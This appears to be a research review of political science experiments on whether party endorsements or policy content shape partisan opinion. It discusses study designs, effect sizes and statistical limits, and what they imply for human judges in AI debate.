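A small average reaction among Republicans can mean that they didn't care which bill they read about, or that they cared but disagreed with one another. If half of a group rates a Medicaid expansion two points higher than a cut and the other half rates it two points lower, the average content effect is zero, even though every member responded strongly. Some Republicans may object to government spending, while others may want the state to pay for a disabled neighbour's wheelchair. In his appendix, Bullock separately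 analyses which Republicans supported the bills that expanded benefits.

Both experiments concerned Medicaid, so they can't show whether the difference is due to Republicans or to the issue. The pattern might reverse on an issue that unites Republicans and divides Democrats. The overall finding that content counts for more may therefore not hold for a particular group of judges, since it depends on how many of them are Democrats and on what they are debating.

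### What the readers took in

Bullock also tested whether party cues discourage people from thinking about policy. He measured how many facts about the bill participants could recall, how long they spent on the article and how many thoughts they listed about it. None of these fell when the article contained party cues. Participants spent about 205 to 210 seconds on the article with or without the cues, or roughly three words a second, which is an ordinary pace for someone reading all of it.

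Cohen had found the same thing in very small groups. With thousands of participants, Bullock could have detected a much smaller drop in effort. Average reading time could still hide a mix of people who skimmed when they saw a party label and people who read more closely. But if party cues had made large numbers of readers give up on the text, at least one of the three measures should have fallen. Cohen and Bullock therefore agree that partisans keep reading after they learn their party's position, but disagree about how much that reading contributes to their opinion.

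Yet most readers retained too little of the article to answer all three of Bullock's factual questions correctly. The opening sentence alone could explain the large content effect, because it says whether the bill would expand or reduce coverage for tens of thousands of low-income residents. A reader who remembered only that sentence could still like the expansion or dislike the cut. The other fifteen paragraphs may have added to the effect, but the result doesn't show that they did.

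Bullock's experiments are therefore better evidence that people use the gist of a policy than that they use its details. The difference could matter in an AI debate, where strong opponents will often agree about the gist and argue over a detail. Two debaters might agree that the expansion covers more people but disagree about whether the state can afford it without cutting school funding, and the answer might depend on one line in a budget table. A judge who can recall only some of three basic facts after a three-and-a-half-minute article may have trouble following such a dispute. If so, she could fall back on the gist or on the party label, and we can't tell which from Bullock's results.

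### Real proposals on the ballot

Bullock's bill was fictional, so his readers had no earlier opinion of it and nothing to gain or lose. Ballot initiatives, on which citizens vote directly, allow a more realistic test. Boudreau and MacKenzie (2014), in *Informing the Electorate?*, ran survey experiments in which people gave their opinions of actual initiatives. They randomly assigned each person to receive party cues, policy information, both or neither.

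Boudreau and MacKenzie found that people who had both party cues and policy information moved away from their party's position when the information gave them a compelling reason to do so. They presented this as a challenge to the claim that citizens follow their party blindly even when they have policy information.

The initiatives were the same for every group, which makes this experiment more like an AI debate than Bullock's was. But the finding applies only to compelling reasons, and these are hard to identify in advance. If we call a reason compelling because it persuaded people, it is trivially true that compelling reasons persuade. To make useful predictions, we need a way to recognise a compelling reason before anyone has responded to it.

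The 2014 experiment also presented policy information from only one side, according to a later article, *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues*. In an AI debate, an opponent would respond. People who depart from their party after hearing one side might return to it once they hear a rebuttal, especially if the rebuttal gives them a respectable reason to side with their party, as they were already inclined to do.

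### A tax on the rich and a tax on everyone

Boudreau and MacKenzie's next experiment, *Wanting What Is Fair* (2018), shows more clearly when information can compete with a party's position, and its results are less favourable to the case for information. They surveyed 1,000 Californians in May and June 2012, about five months before the state voted on a pair of tax increases. One raised income taxes on people earning more than $250,000 a year, by 1% to 3% depending on income. The other added a quarter of a cent to the sales tax. The Democratic Party supported both and the Republican Party opposed both.

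All respondents read a short description of each tax and a brief argument from each side. For some, the text attributed these arguments to Democrats and Republicans instead of to "supporters" and "opponents". Others saw graphs showing that the richest fifth of Californians had received a growing share of the state's income while the share of the poorest two-fifths had shrunk. The rest received both the party labels and the graphs, or neither. The graphs gave people a reason to support the income tax, which only the rich would pay, and to oppose the sales tax, which charges rich and poor the same rate.

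The graphs gave most respondents new information. Before seeing them, respondents had estimated how California's income was divided and said how they would like it divided. The richest fifth received 61.3% of it, but Democrats guessed 42.6% and Republicans 32.4%. Democrats wanted the richest fifth to receive 25.7%, and Republicans 28.3%. So Republicans believed that the state was already close to their ideal, but the graphs showed that the top share was more than twice what they thought right.

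| Respondents | Support for the income tax with neither | With party cues | With inequality information | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 26% | 24% | 40% | 29% |
| Democrats | 91% | 93% | 88% | 92% |

The information alone raised Republican support for the tax by 14 points. The party cue alone had almost no effect, probably because Republicans already knew what their party thought of raising taxes. But when respondents received both, the information raised support by only 5 points, from 24% with the cue alone to 29%.

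This is close to the pattern in which a cue cancels an argument, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that information reliably beats endorsement. Republicans who saw only the graphs responded to them, even though they could surely have guessed that their party opposed the tax. Seeing that opposition stated apparently prevented the response. If that holds more widely, a debater could weaken the effect of an opponent's evidence by mentioning an endorsement that the judge already knows about.

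The evidence for this cancellation is weak, however. The effect of the information was 9 points smaller with the cue than without it. Even if 400 of the 1,000 respondents were Republicans, a generous guess for California, each group would have contained only 100 of them, and the standard error of that difference would also be about 9 points. Boudreau and MacKenzie showed that the information had a significant effect without the cue, and that support with both the cue and the information did not differ significantly from support with neither. Those two results don't establish that the cue reduced the effect of the information.

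They then asked why people who had the cue might not respond to the graphs. Partisans might argue against the graphs in their heads, which psychologists call *motivated reasoning*. This should take time, so people who saw both the graphs and the cue would answer more slowly than people who saw only the graphs. Alternatively, partisans might use the cue as a shortcut and answer more quickly. The response times fit the shortcut explanation. Bullock did not find that the cue saved time, but he measured how long people spent on an article, while Boudreau and MacKenzie measured how long they took to give an opinion. Someone could read the whole article and then simply adopt her party's position.

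Shortcuts might appeal mainly to people who dislike thinking hard. In both of his experiments, Bullock measured *need for cognition*, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thought. Boudreau and MacKenzie had only rough stand-ins for it, education and interest in politics, and found that party cues had largely similar effects at different levels of both. But even with a good measure of the trait, such comparisons can't isolate the effect of thinking harder, because people who enjoy thinking also differ in what they know and which news they follow.

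The sales tax produced the opposite pattern. Here the information conflicted with the Democratic Party's position, and it had a substantial effect on Democrats and very little on Republicans. Without cues or graphs, 67% of Democrats supported this tax, so they had much more room to change their minds than on the income tax, which 91% already favoured. On both taxes, the information moved the partisans whom it gave a reason to disagree with their party. This makes it doubtful that Republicans are generally less responsive to information than Democrats, although Bullock's second experiment might suggest that they are.

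Other evidence from ballot campaigns is also mixed. Boudreau and MacKenzie found in *Ballot Box Representation* that party cues and policy information both help voters make choices that match their ideology, so following an endorsement need not lead people away from what they want. But in *How People Make up their Minds*, a dissertation on campaigns in Switzerland and California, Barbieri (2025) reports an experiment in which voters followed the party cue when it conflicted with the policy information.

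Even in the tax experiment, some people followed the information rather than their party. Boudreau and MacKenzie separately analyzed respondents who wanted the poorest two-fifths of Californians to have a larger share of income than they believed these groups had. Among Republicans in this group, the graphs raised support for the income tax even when the text said their party opposed it. Boudreau and MacKenzie had predicted this because they expected a conflict between a person's values and her party's position to motivate her to examine the evidence herself.

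The study couldn't assign values at random, so these Republicans may have been easier to persuade for some other reason, such as a weaker attachment to the party. But the result suggests one way to recognise a compelling reason in advance. The graphs showed these Republicans that something they already disliked was worse than they had thought, and the tax was a way to address it. To get a judge to break with her party, a debater would have to find a fact that bears on the judge's own values in this way, which is harder than finding one that is merely true and relevant.

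## The case that endorsements and arguments add together

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand argue that endorsements and arguments both shape political opinion without either cancelling the other. They found that learning a party leader's view moved people toward it, and that an opposing argument moved people away from it by about as much whether or not they had heard from the leader. If they are right, Cohen was right that endorsements are powerful, and Bullock was right that partisans use what they read.

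Boudreau and MacKenzie found weak evidence that a party's stated position can cancel the effect of an argument, but their experiment was small and covered only two taxes. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand had more than five times as many participants and covered 24 issues.

### Arguments against Trump and Biden

A September 2021 survey covered over 5,000 Republicans who had voted for Donald Trump and Democrats who had voted for Joe Biden. According to Rand and Tappin's article for MIT IDE, each participant gave opinions on five of 24 issues, including assisted suicide, the death penalty, the estate tax, foreign aid and tariffs on Chinese imports. Before answering, participants saw their leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither. They answered on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

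One question was whether the military should be allowed to use techniques such as waterboarding on suspected terrorists. Some Trump voters read a paragraph citing a 2014 Senate report's finding that such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence. The paragraph argued against torturing people for mostly useless information, on the grounds that "America is better than that." Some also learned that Trump supported these techniques.

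The messages changed opinions by a similar amount whether or not participants knew that their leader disagreed. The researchers had expected Trump's position to make his voters less receptive to the messages. Cues about the leader's position also changed opinions, often by more than the messages did. The pattern held across issues, demographic groups and types of cue.

Unlike smaller experiments, this one could have detected a sizeable interaction. Its 5,000 participants gave five answers each, for a total of 25,000, or about 6,250 per condition if the conditions were equal in size. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.6 points. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because answers from the same person aren't independent. But even if the standard error were 1.2 points, the researchers would almost certainly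 have noticed the cues cancelling a 6-point argument effect. They could have missed a one-point reduction in that effect.

Rand allows that party endorsements may slightly reduce the effect of arguments. In *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), an MIT Sloan press release, he says that any such interference seems to be "relatively minor, uncommon or may be avoided with ease".

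The evidence about any single issue is much weaker. Each issue had roughly 260 answers per condition, which gives a standard error of about 3 points for the interaction. The researchers showed that cues don't generally cancel arguments, but a few of the 24 issues could be exceptions, and an especially partisan issue chosen for an AI debate might be one too.

Another difficulty is that many participants must have already known some of the leaders' positions. Trump voters, for example, would have known his views on border restrictions. If everyone had known their leader's position, the people who saw only the message would also have read it with that position in mind. The experiment would then have found no interaction even if party loyalty weakened the argument's effect. The cues did change opinions, so they must have informed or at least reminded many participants of their leader's position,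 which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, independently checked the analysis. Their work was part of a project by the Institute for Replication and the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* to re-examine findings the journal has published. They reproduced the main results blindly, and the results held up in several additional robustness checks. An error in the analysis is therefore an unlikely explanation for the finding. Showing that new participants would respond to new messages in the same way would take another experiment.

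### Separate pieces of evidence

The researchers also wanted to know why cues work. If cues worked mainly by triggering a loyalty that distorts how people read opposing evidence, the messages should have had less effect on people who saw a cue. The effect was no smaller, so the researchers concluded that participants treated the cue and the message as independent pieces of information.

Probability theory gives one way to understand how an endorsement and an argument could have nearly additive effects. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a policy would do more good than harm. She trusts her party's leader, and his opposition lowers her odds from 1:1 to 1:3, or a 25% chance. A good argument for the policy doubles her odds. Without his opposition, the argument would raise her estimate by 17 points, from 50% to 67%. With it, the argument raises her estimate by 15 points, from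 25% to 40%, so the effects are close to additive. She has given full weight to both pieces of evidence and still thinks her leader is probably right.

The comparison works less well for opinions that depend on values. In the discussion recorded in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), the political scientist Andrew Little asked how anyone could apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, to an attitude. Someone could use the formula to work out how a Senate report should change her estimate of whether torture produces intelligence, but not to decide how much reliable intelligence would justify torture.

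The experiment does not establish the MIT Sloan release's claim that cues are influential because they contain useful information and not because of blind loyalty. A loyal Republican might move one point toward Trump's position on every issue out of loyalty alone, then half a point back when she reads a good argument. Her responses would be perfectly additive even though she learned nothing from the cue. The experiment is evidence against loyalty distorting how people read arguments, but it can't rule out loyalty shifting their opinions independently of the arguments.

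The researchers suggest that the messages worked by appealing to values and identities other than party. The waterboarding message fits this explanation because it appeals to the presumption of innocence and to pride in being American. Boudreau and MacKenzie found something similar among Republicans who wanted the poor to have a larger share of income. In both cases, people had their own reasons to disagree with their party.

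### Opposing groups that move in parallel

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the Yale political scientist Alexander Coppock (2021) argues that when opposing groups such as Democrats and Republicans hear the same argument, they move in the same direction by about the same amount, so they remain about as far apart as before. For example, an argument for immigration makes both supporters and opponents of immigration slightly more favourable to it.

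The strong form of Coppock's hypothesis is that an argument has exactly the same effect on everyone, which he admits is false. The weak form is that arguments don't produce *backlash*, in which people become more opposed to a position after reading a case for it. He thinks backlash has probably happened somewhere, but he found no instance of it in the experiments he reports.

In one experiment, he and two colleagues tested 518 policy professionals, such as congressional staff and journalists, and 860 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some participants read an article of about 1,000 words from the *Wall Street Journal*, in which the Republican senator Rand Paul proposed a flat income tax of 14.5% and replied to the objections that it would favour the rich and increase the deficit. The others read no article. All participants rated a flat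 tax from 1 to 7.

| Readers | Increase in support | Standard error | Percent of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans on Mechanical Turk | 1.13 | 0.20 | 19% |
| Democrats on Mechanical Turk | 0.54 | 0.15 | 9% |
| Republican policy professionals | 0.52 | 0.25 | 9% |
| Democratic policy professionals | 0.29 | 0.20 | 5% |

All four groups moved toward Paul's position, though the increase among Democratic professionals could be due to chance. But "parallel" overstates the similarity in the Mechanical Turk results, where Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats. The difference of 0.59 points is more than twice its standard error, and it widened a gap between the parties that was already over a point. John Sides, another participant in the critics' discussion, asked whether such uneven movement was parallel persuasion or a sign that partisans resist some arguments.

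The article identified Paul as a Republican. This party cue may have helped him with Republicans and hurt him with Democrats, which could explain part of the difference. Coppock thinks the article persuaded readers mostly through its arguments, because Paul was mainly contrasting his plan with those of other Republicans. Either way, the Democrats on Mechanical Turk became more favourable to a flat tax after reading a Republican politician's case for it.

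Parallel updating is compatible with large cue effects because Coppock's claim excludes cues. He defines persuasive information as facts and arguments meant to move opinion in a particular direction. A party cue has no single direction, since news that Republicans support a bill usually attracts Republicans and repels Democrats. He suspects that such cues are one of the main reasons the parties are so far apart. Cues would then help set the distance between the parties, while an argument would move both in the same direction by the same amount.

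Coppock (2019), in an earlier draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that making someone angry doesn't mean you failed to persuade her, and illustrates this with an invented Thanksgiving dinner. A progressive listens to her conservative uncle argue for a wall on the Mexican border. Her support for the wall drops from 2 to 1 out of 100, because she now associates it even more with people she finds bigoted. Her support for other border security rises from 20 to 25, because he mentioned some threats that seemed real. Her liking for her uncle falls from 90 to 8. If Coppock is right, researchers shouldn't assume that a judge who dislikes an AI debater or its argument was unmoved by the argument.

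Parallel updating doesn't by itself show that cues and arguments are additive. Democrats and Republicans would still move in parallel if hearing from their own leaders halved an argument's effect on both groups. To test for additivity, researchers have to compare the argument's effect on people who saw the cue with its effect on people who didn't, as Tappin, Berinsky and Rand did.

### Vaccines, masks and Donald Trump

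Endorsements and information had very different effects during the COVID-19 pandemic. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues report ten experiments with 85,191 American respondents in *Endorsements vs. information* (2025). In October 2020, before vaccines were available, they asked people how likely they would be to take one. On average, telling people that Trump endorsed the vaccine lowered the share who said they were likely to take it by 9 percentage points. The endorsement made Democrats less willing to take it and strong Republicans more willing.

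Information, by contrast, had about the same estimated effect on Democrats and Republicans in October 2022. A warning about a winter surge, with advice that boosters gave the best protection, raised the share of vaccinated adults who intended to get a booster by 8 points.

The other information experiments give weaker evidence of parallel movement. Only two of the five produced a clear increase, and Baxter-King and colleagues also count it as parallel when a message persuades neither party. They could rule out a difference between the parties of more than 10 points in only three of the five. A 10-point difference would be large, since the booster message had an effect of 8 points.

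The experiments mostly tested endorsements and information separately, but the one in October 2020 included a small test of the combination. Half of the respondents also read that the vaccine would help protect other people. The effects of the endorsements didn't differ significantly between the two halves. This is consistent with an additive pattern, but it is weak evidence, because one sentence about protecting others may have persuaded hardly anyone, which would have left little effect for an endorsement to cancel.

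### Bare positions, short messages and immediate answers

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand acknowledge that their participants learned the leaders' positions without hearing reasons for them. Outside the experiment, leaders usually give reasons, which friendly media repeat. A Trump voter who had also heard why Trump thought waterboarding worked might have had an answer to the Senate report's findings. The experiment therefore shows that an endorsement without reasons doesn't stop people from responding to an argument. A judge in an AI debate would usually hear the endorsement from a debater who also gave reasons for it.

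The researchers also concede that other messages might have produced different results, although they tested a wider range than earlier experimenters had. Their waterboarding message was a single paragraph, so the result is weak evidence about arguments that take several pages to develop. Coppock's flat-tax experiment is slightly better evidence, because people from both parties responded to a 1,000-word article with a fairly complicated argument. But the article is still far shorter than a long debate, and Coppock didn't vary the party cue.

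Some of Coppock's critics doubted that we can learn much about real politics from survey experiments. Sides and Eunji Kim pointed out that most political messages contain group cues, which Coppock sets aside. Jamie Druckman answered that content can matter even when cues are present, and cited Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's experiment as an example. Sides accepted that survey experiments had shown this but objected that they force people to read information they might otherwise avoid. That objection applies less to AI debate, because reading the arguments is the judge's job.

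The effects of arguments are also small. Coppock estimates that an opinion article, a video advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding usually shifts opinion by about five percentage points. He expects small effects because people would otherwise change their minds with every new advertisement. After ten days, only a third to a half of the effect typically remains.

We can't assume that cue effects last any longer. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* notes that researchers have often measured how long the effects of information last but have rarely done so for cues. If a cue's large effect mostly disappeared ten minutes after a survey, the cue would not be a powerful influence on public opinion. But a debate judge may give her verdict as soon as she finishes reading, in which case the immediate effects matter most.

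### What it means to override an argument

A party's position could override an argument by making people ignore it, or by having a bigger effect of its own. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand have good evidence that party positions don't generally make people ignore arguments, but their results are compatible with party positions having the bigger effect.

A hypothetical group of 100 partisans shows how this could affect verdicts. Their support for a bill averages 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25. Anyone above 50 votes for the bill, so at first 50 of them would vote for it. Their leader then opposes the bill, which lowers everyone's support by 10 points and leaves about 34 in favour. An argument for the bill raises everyone's support by 6 points, which brings the number in favour back up to about 44.

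The argument raised the support of all 100 people but changed the votes of only about nine, whose support had been just below 50. Most of the group still voted with the leader. An experimenter who recorded only the votes could easily conclude that the majority had ignored the argument, even though it had raised their support as much as everyone else's.

A longer debate might give arguments an advantage. According to Little, the effect of a cue may have an upper limit, because someone who already knows her party's position may learn nothing from hearing it again, while a new argument can give her another reason to change her mind. In the example, a second argument that added 6 points would raise average support to 52 and put a narrow majority in favour of the bill. But this assumes that the second argument has as much effect as the first and that nobody answers either.

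## Why the experiments disagree: amount of text, bundled rhetoric and choice of issue

Cohen and Bullock both asked American partisans about benefits for people with low incomes, but the party cue had the larger effect in Cohen's first study, while the policy did in Bullock's experiments. Bullock gave his readers far more text, Cohen's endorsements came with persuasive quotations, and other researchers have found that cues work better on some issues than on others. The distance between the policies each researcher compared may also matter.

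If longer text is what weakens party cues, a long AI debate should help a judge on any topic. If the choice of issue matters more, the same kind of debate could work well on abortion and badly on an obscure regulation.

Bullock's online appendix shows that the disagreement goes well beyond these two researchers. The experiments that varied both cues and content, excluding one article that measured vote shares, found cue effects of 3% to 43% of the scale and content effects of 1% to 28%. The lowest figures come from Riggle and colleagues, who had students rate candidates. The appendix's table also includes *Can Partisan Cues Diminish Democratic Accountability?* (Arceneaux 2007), which varied a candidate's party and his position on one of two issues.

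| Experimenter | Text about the policy | Cue effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berinsky | 1 to 3 sentences | 12% to 22% | 5% to 12% |
| Arceneaux | 2 to 3 sentences | 17% or 27%, depending on the issue | 4% or 28%, depending on the issue |
| Cohen | 1 to 2 paragraphs | 25% to 43% | 15% to 21% |
| Bullock | 10 paragraphs | 9% to 11% | 21% to 28% |

### How much text people read

Bullock's readers had the longest text and showed the smallest cue effect in the table, as we would expect if information makes a cue less necessary. The other rows fit this explanation less well. Cohen's students read more about the policy than Berinsky's or Arceneaux's participants did, yet the cue moved them more. On one of Arceneaux's issues, two or three sentences produced a content effect of 28%, as large as the one Bullock got from ten paragraphs. In one of Riggle and colleagues' studies, a single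 line on each of six policies produced a content effect of 23%.

A short text can evidently have a large effect if it tells people something they care about. But comparing these studies can't isolate the effect of length, because they also differ in their participants, their issues, and whether they asked about a policy or a candidate. Neither Cohen nor Bullock randomly assigned people to read a long or a short description of a policy.

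Researchers have come closer to a proper test by randomly giving some people information that others lack. Such information weakened the party cue in Tappin and McKay's experiments, summarised in NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026). This is good evidence that some information weakens a cue more than none does, but not that ten paragraphs weaken it more than two. Readers who learn from the first two paragraphs who would gain and who would pay may learn little of importance from the other eight.

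### Endorsements that came with arguments

The report Cohen's students read gave the number of legislators from each party who supported the plan and also quoted a Democrat and a Republican. If Democrats backed the plan, the Democrat said it would "lighten the financial burden of the poor" and the Republican called it too costly. If Republicans backed it, the Democrat dismissed it as "only a band-aid effort" and the Republican said it provided enough coverage without undermining the work ethic.

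As Cohen describes them, these quotations depended on which party backed the plan, not on the plan itself. Some students read a Republican complaining about the cost of a plan that paid $250 a month for a year and a half, and others read a Democrat dismissing the most lavish welfare plan in the country as a band-aid. Students were reading arguments about how generous the plan was as well as an endorsement, so Cohen's cue effect combines the effects of both.

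Cohen's small follow-up without the quotations bears on this objection, though he ran it mainly for another reason. Participants had denied that their party influenced them, and he realised that they might have been right if the quoted arguments had persuaded them. He also had the 29 students seal their answers in envelopes and put them in a drop-box, so that nobody would hide their party's influence to avoid looking foolish.

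The cue lowered support by 0.42 points less without the quotations than with them. Cohen's test statistics imply a standard error of about 0.55 points for that difference, so the quotations may have added nothing, or they may have produced a substantial part of the original effect.

The follow-up also doesn't show that an endorsement without rhetoric would still outweigh the policy. Cohen used only the generous plan, so he couldn't measure the effect of content. He compared people across experiments, but to separate the effects of endorsement and rhetoric properly, he would have had to assign the quotations at random within one experiment, independently of the endorsement.

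Bullock kept the arguments the same when he swapped the parties, but changed them when he changed the bill. So each researcher combined arguments with whichever factor turned out to be stronger in his study. Removing the arguments would probably bring the two sets of results closer together.

Removing the effect of the bundled arguments probably wouldn't make Cohen's and Bullock's results agree. Suppose the arguments shifted opinion by 10% of the scale in each study, twice what Coppock estimates for a typical persuasive message. Cohen's cue effect would fall from 43% to 33%, still more than double his content effect of 15%. Bullock's content effect would fall from 28% to 18%, still larger than his cue effect of 11%.

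### Abortion and environmental regulation

Arceneaux randomly assigned the issue. In January 2005, he had 1,126 American adults read a short, fake *New York Times* web article about Kirk Watson, a fictional candidate for Congress. The article called Watson a Democrat or a Republican. Some people read that he supported or opposed abortion rights, and others read that he wanted either the federal government or state and local governments to lead on environmental policy. Readers then rated on a five-point scale how much they wanted him to win.

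Changing Watson's position moved these ratings by 28% of the scale on abortion and by only 4% on the environment. Bullock's appendix, which calculates the effects from Arceneaux's data, lists 17% and 27% for changing Watson's party but doesn't show which figure belongs to which issue. The 17% probably belongs to abortion, because *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* cites Arceneaux as evidence that cues have little effect there. In that case, content had a larger effect than the cue on abortion (28% against 17%) and a smaller one on the environment (4% against 27%). If the cue figures are the other way round, content had only a slightly larger effect on abortion (28% against 27%) and still a much smaller one on the environment (4% against 17%).

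Arceneaux studied when people punish their own party's candidate for abandoning the party's usual position. Republicans rated a pro-choice Republican 1.25 points (31% of the scale) lower than a pro-life one. Democrats rated a pro-life Democrat only 0.37 points lower than a pro-choice one, although the difference was 1.20 points among self-described liberal Democrats. On the environment, neither party's supporters lowered their ratings by more than about a fifth of a point, which could be chance.

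On abortion, then, Republicans responded more strongly to content than Democrats did, the reverse of Bullock's result on Medicaid.

Knowing more about politics made a difference only on abortion. The least politically aware Democrats didn't mark down the pro-life Democrat at all, while the more aware ones did. On the environment, even well-informed partisans supported their candidate about equally whichever position he took.

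Arceneaux assigned the issue at random, so differences between the groups of readers probably don't explain these results. It is harder to establish why the issues produced different results, since he used only one of each kind. He attributes the difference to *salience*, or how prominent an issue is in public debate. But Watson's two positions were also further apart on abortion. He either defended a woman's right to choose or opposed abortion with a few exceptions. In both environmental versions, he wanted to protect the environment and differed only on which level of government should do it. Many readers may have ignored his position on the environment because they saw little difference between the two.

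We should also expect party to count for more when people judge a candidate than when they judge a bill. A member of Congress votes on hundreds of things, and a reader can infer something about all of them from Watson's party. An AI debate about one bill is closer to Bullock's task than to Arceneaux's.

### Issues that are hard to place

In the experiment summarised for LSE, Chong and Mullinix found that people relied more on their party when a policy was hard for them to classify as liberal or conservative. Democrats had the most trouble classifying a choice between sales and income taxes, while Republicans struggled with preschool funding. Both groups could easily classify unemployment benefits.

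They also gave respondents more information about the policies. Democrats would back either side of the tax question if their party did, until they learned that sales taxes are regressive, meaning these taxes take a larger share of income from the poor. Republicans followed their party to either side of the preschool question until they learned which groups and values were at stake. *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* reports that information had the most effect relative to cues when it identified the values a policy served and the people it would help or hurt.

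This helps explain why the amount of text predicts the results so poorly. A Democrat can learn what she needs to know about a tax from one sentence stating that poor families would pay more, but might not learn it from three paragraphs about how the state would administer the tax. When the issue is abortion, most readers don't need even one sentence of explanation.

Comparing unemployment benefits with the other two policies provides fairly weak evidence, because the issues differ in more than how easily people can place them ideologically. Adding information is a better test, since it makes the same issue clearer to some people than to others. But telling Democrats that a tax is regressive also gives them an argument against it. Their party may have lost influence because they now understood where the policy belonged ideologically, because the argument persuaded them, or both.

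Ambiguity doesn't explain the disagreement between Cohen and Bullock very well. Cohen thought that a party could sway people only when a policy was open to interpretation, yet his students had no trouble telling the welfare plans apart. When he showed another 39 students the milder plans from Study 3, unlabeled, 35 correctly identified the generous one. His plans were about as easy to place as Bullock's Medicaid bills, and the party cue still outweighed the content. His choice of strong partisans as participants may matter more here than the issue.

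### Issues people care about

An issue's importance to a particular person has a more complicated effect than Arceneaux's experiment on issue prominence suggests. In *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope (2023) asked 978 Americans shortly before the 2018 election how much they cared about 20 issues. After the election, the same people answered a policy question on each issue. Some questions mentioned that Trump took the liberal side, some that he took the conservative side, and others didn't mention his position.

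Hearing that Trump took the liberal side of an issue moved opinion in a liberal direction by about 16% of the scale among Republicans who didn't care about the issue at all, and by 11% among those who cared very much. The pattern reversed when they heard that he took the conservative side, which had an effect of only 3% on Republicans who didn't care and 9% on those who cared very much.

| What Republicans read | Effect if they cared "not at all" | Effect if they cared "very much" |
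|---|---|---|
| Trump takes the liberal side | 16% toward the liberal side | 11% toward the liberal side |
| Trump takes the conservative side | 3% toward the conservative side | 9% toward the conservative side |

Caring about an issue therefore made Republicans harder to lead away from their party's usual position and easier to lead further toward it. A judge with strong feelings about gun control might resist a surprising endorsement but be very receptive to an expected one. Cohen found that surprising endorsements worked best, but he chose only students who felt strongly about welfare, so he couldn't compare them with students who didn't.

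Barber and Pope assigned the cues at random but could only measure, not assign, how much people cared about each issue. People who care more about an issue may also know more about it or have firmer opinions. The pattern remained when Barber and Pope compared each person's answers on issues she cares about with her own answers on other issues, so fixed differences between people, such as a generally stubborn temperament, can't explain it. They didn't vary the content of the policies, however, so their study can't show whether content outweighs a cue on important issues.

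When Barber and Pope replaced each person's own rating with the average importance of the issue to the public, the pattern disappeared. This casts some doubt on Arceneaux's explanation, because he treats salience as a feature of the issue, not of the reader. Perhaps abortion mattered in his experiment because so many of his Republican readers cared about it personally. Someone choosing judges for an AI debate would learn more from asking them how much they care about the topic than from knowing that it is often in the news.

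### How far apart the two policies are

Whether party outweighs policy depends partly on how far apart the policies are. Party would probably matter more than a one-dollar difference in benefits, but less than a proposal to abolish them. With candidates, the number of issues on which they disagree with their supporters also matters. *The Limits of Partisan Loyalty* (Mummolo, Peterson and Westwood, 2021) found that the average voter would probably still choose her own party's candidate until he took positions she disliked on four or more salient issues. Two experiments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about party if one gave the candidate a single such position and the other gave him six.

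The cues also vary in size. Bullock swapped the parties' positions. Berinsky compared a war that both parties opposed with a war that both supported. Barber and Pope compared a leader's stated position with no mention of it. Expressing the effects as a percentage of the scale therefore makes them look more comparable than they are.

Distance can't explain why Cohen found a smaller content effect than Bullock. Cohen's plans were already more extreme than any real American programme, so he should have found a huge effect if distance were all that mattered.

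Only Bullock tested distance by random assignment, by adding milder bills in his second experiment. Changing a cut to an expansion moved the average rating by 1.46 points for the large bills and 1.15 points for the milder ones. The milder bills affected 90% fewer people, but the content effect was only about a fifth smaller. Bullock's result therefore doesn't depend on using unusually drastic bills.

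It does depend on comparing an expansion with a cut. We can use the same two figures to estimate the effect of changing a bill's size but not its direction. Going from the large cut to the large expansion takes three steps: large cut to small cut, small cut to small expansion, and small expansion to large expansion. The three steps together are worth 1.46 points, and the middle step is worth 1.15. That leaves 0.31 points for the other two, an average of about 0.16 each.

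| Change in Bullock's second experiment | Average effect | Percent of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Large cut to large expansion | 1.46 points | 24% |
| Small cut to small expansion | 1.15 points | 19% |
| Reversing the party cue | 0.54 points | 9% |
| Changing a bill's size but not its direction | 0.16 points | 3% |

Responses from the same participants, reading equally detailed articles, can therefore support either conclusion. Content had more than twice the effect of the party cue when it determined whether poor people gained or lost coverage, but less than a third of the cue's effect when it determined only how many people gained or lost it. Some readers may have preferred a larger expansion and others a smaller one, so individual reactions could have been stronger than the average suggests. Even so, two AI systems debating whether Medicaid should cover 10,000 or 100,000 more people would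 be asking the judge to care about a difference that Bullock's readers, on average, barely responded to.

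## Whether information or effortful thinking weakens the party cue

A long AI debate gives the judge a lot of information about a bill, but it also takes effort to follow. In Tappin and McKay's experiments, information made people rely less on the party label, while effort made no measurable difference. If the same is true of debates, asking a judge to concentrate won't by itself make her verdict less partisan, and the information in the transcript matters more.

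### Separating information from effort

Tappin and McKay argue that earlier tests weren't decisive. Information and effort are hard to separate, partly because people who enjoy effortful thought probably also know more about politics. They may also know their party's position before an experimenter mentions it, in which case the cue will seem weak only because it adds nothing new. Giving people a longer article doesn't separate information from effort, since it contains more information and takes more effort to read.

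Tappin and his colleague instead varied information and effort in two large experiments with American adults. According to the research funder NOMIS Foundation, they showed some participants factual details about a policy and put others in conditions that required more mental effort.

Earlier work also suggests that information weakens the cue. Bullock (2007) showed in three experiments on representative national samples that party cues influence even extremely well-informed people, though less so the more they know about matters relevant to the policy. The newer experiments make it less likely that effortful thinking explains such findings.

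The result for effort supports only a limited conclusion, because someone who thinks harder about a proposal can only use what she already knows or can work out. If she has read one sentence about moving money between two agencies, she won't discover which services would suffer by thinking for another minute. A debate judge has pages of material and has to pay attention to learn from them, so effort may help her indirectly, by letting her take in more of what the debaters say about the bill.

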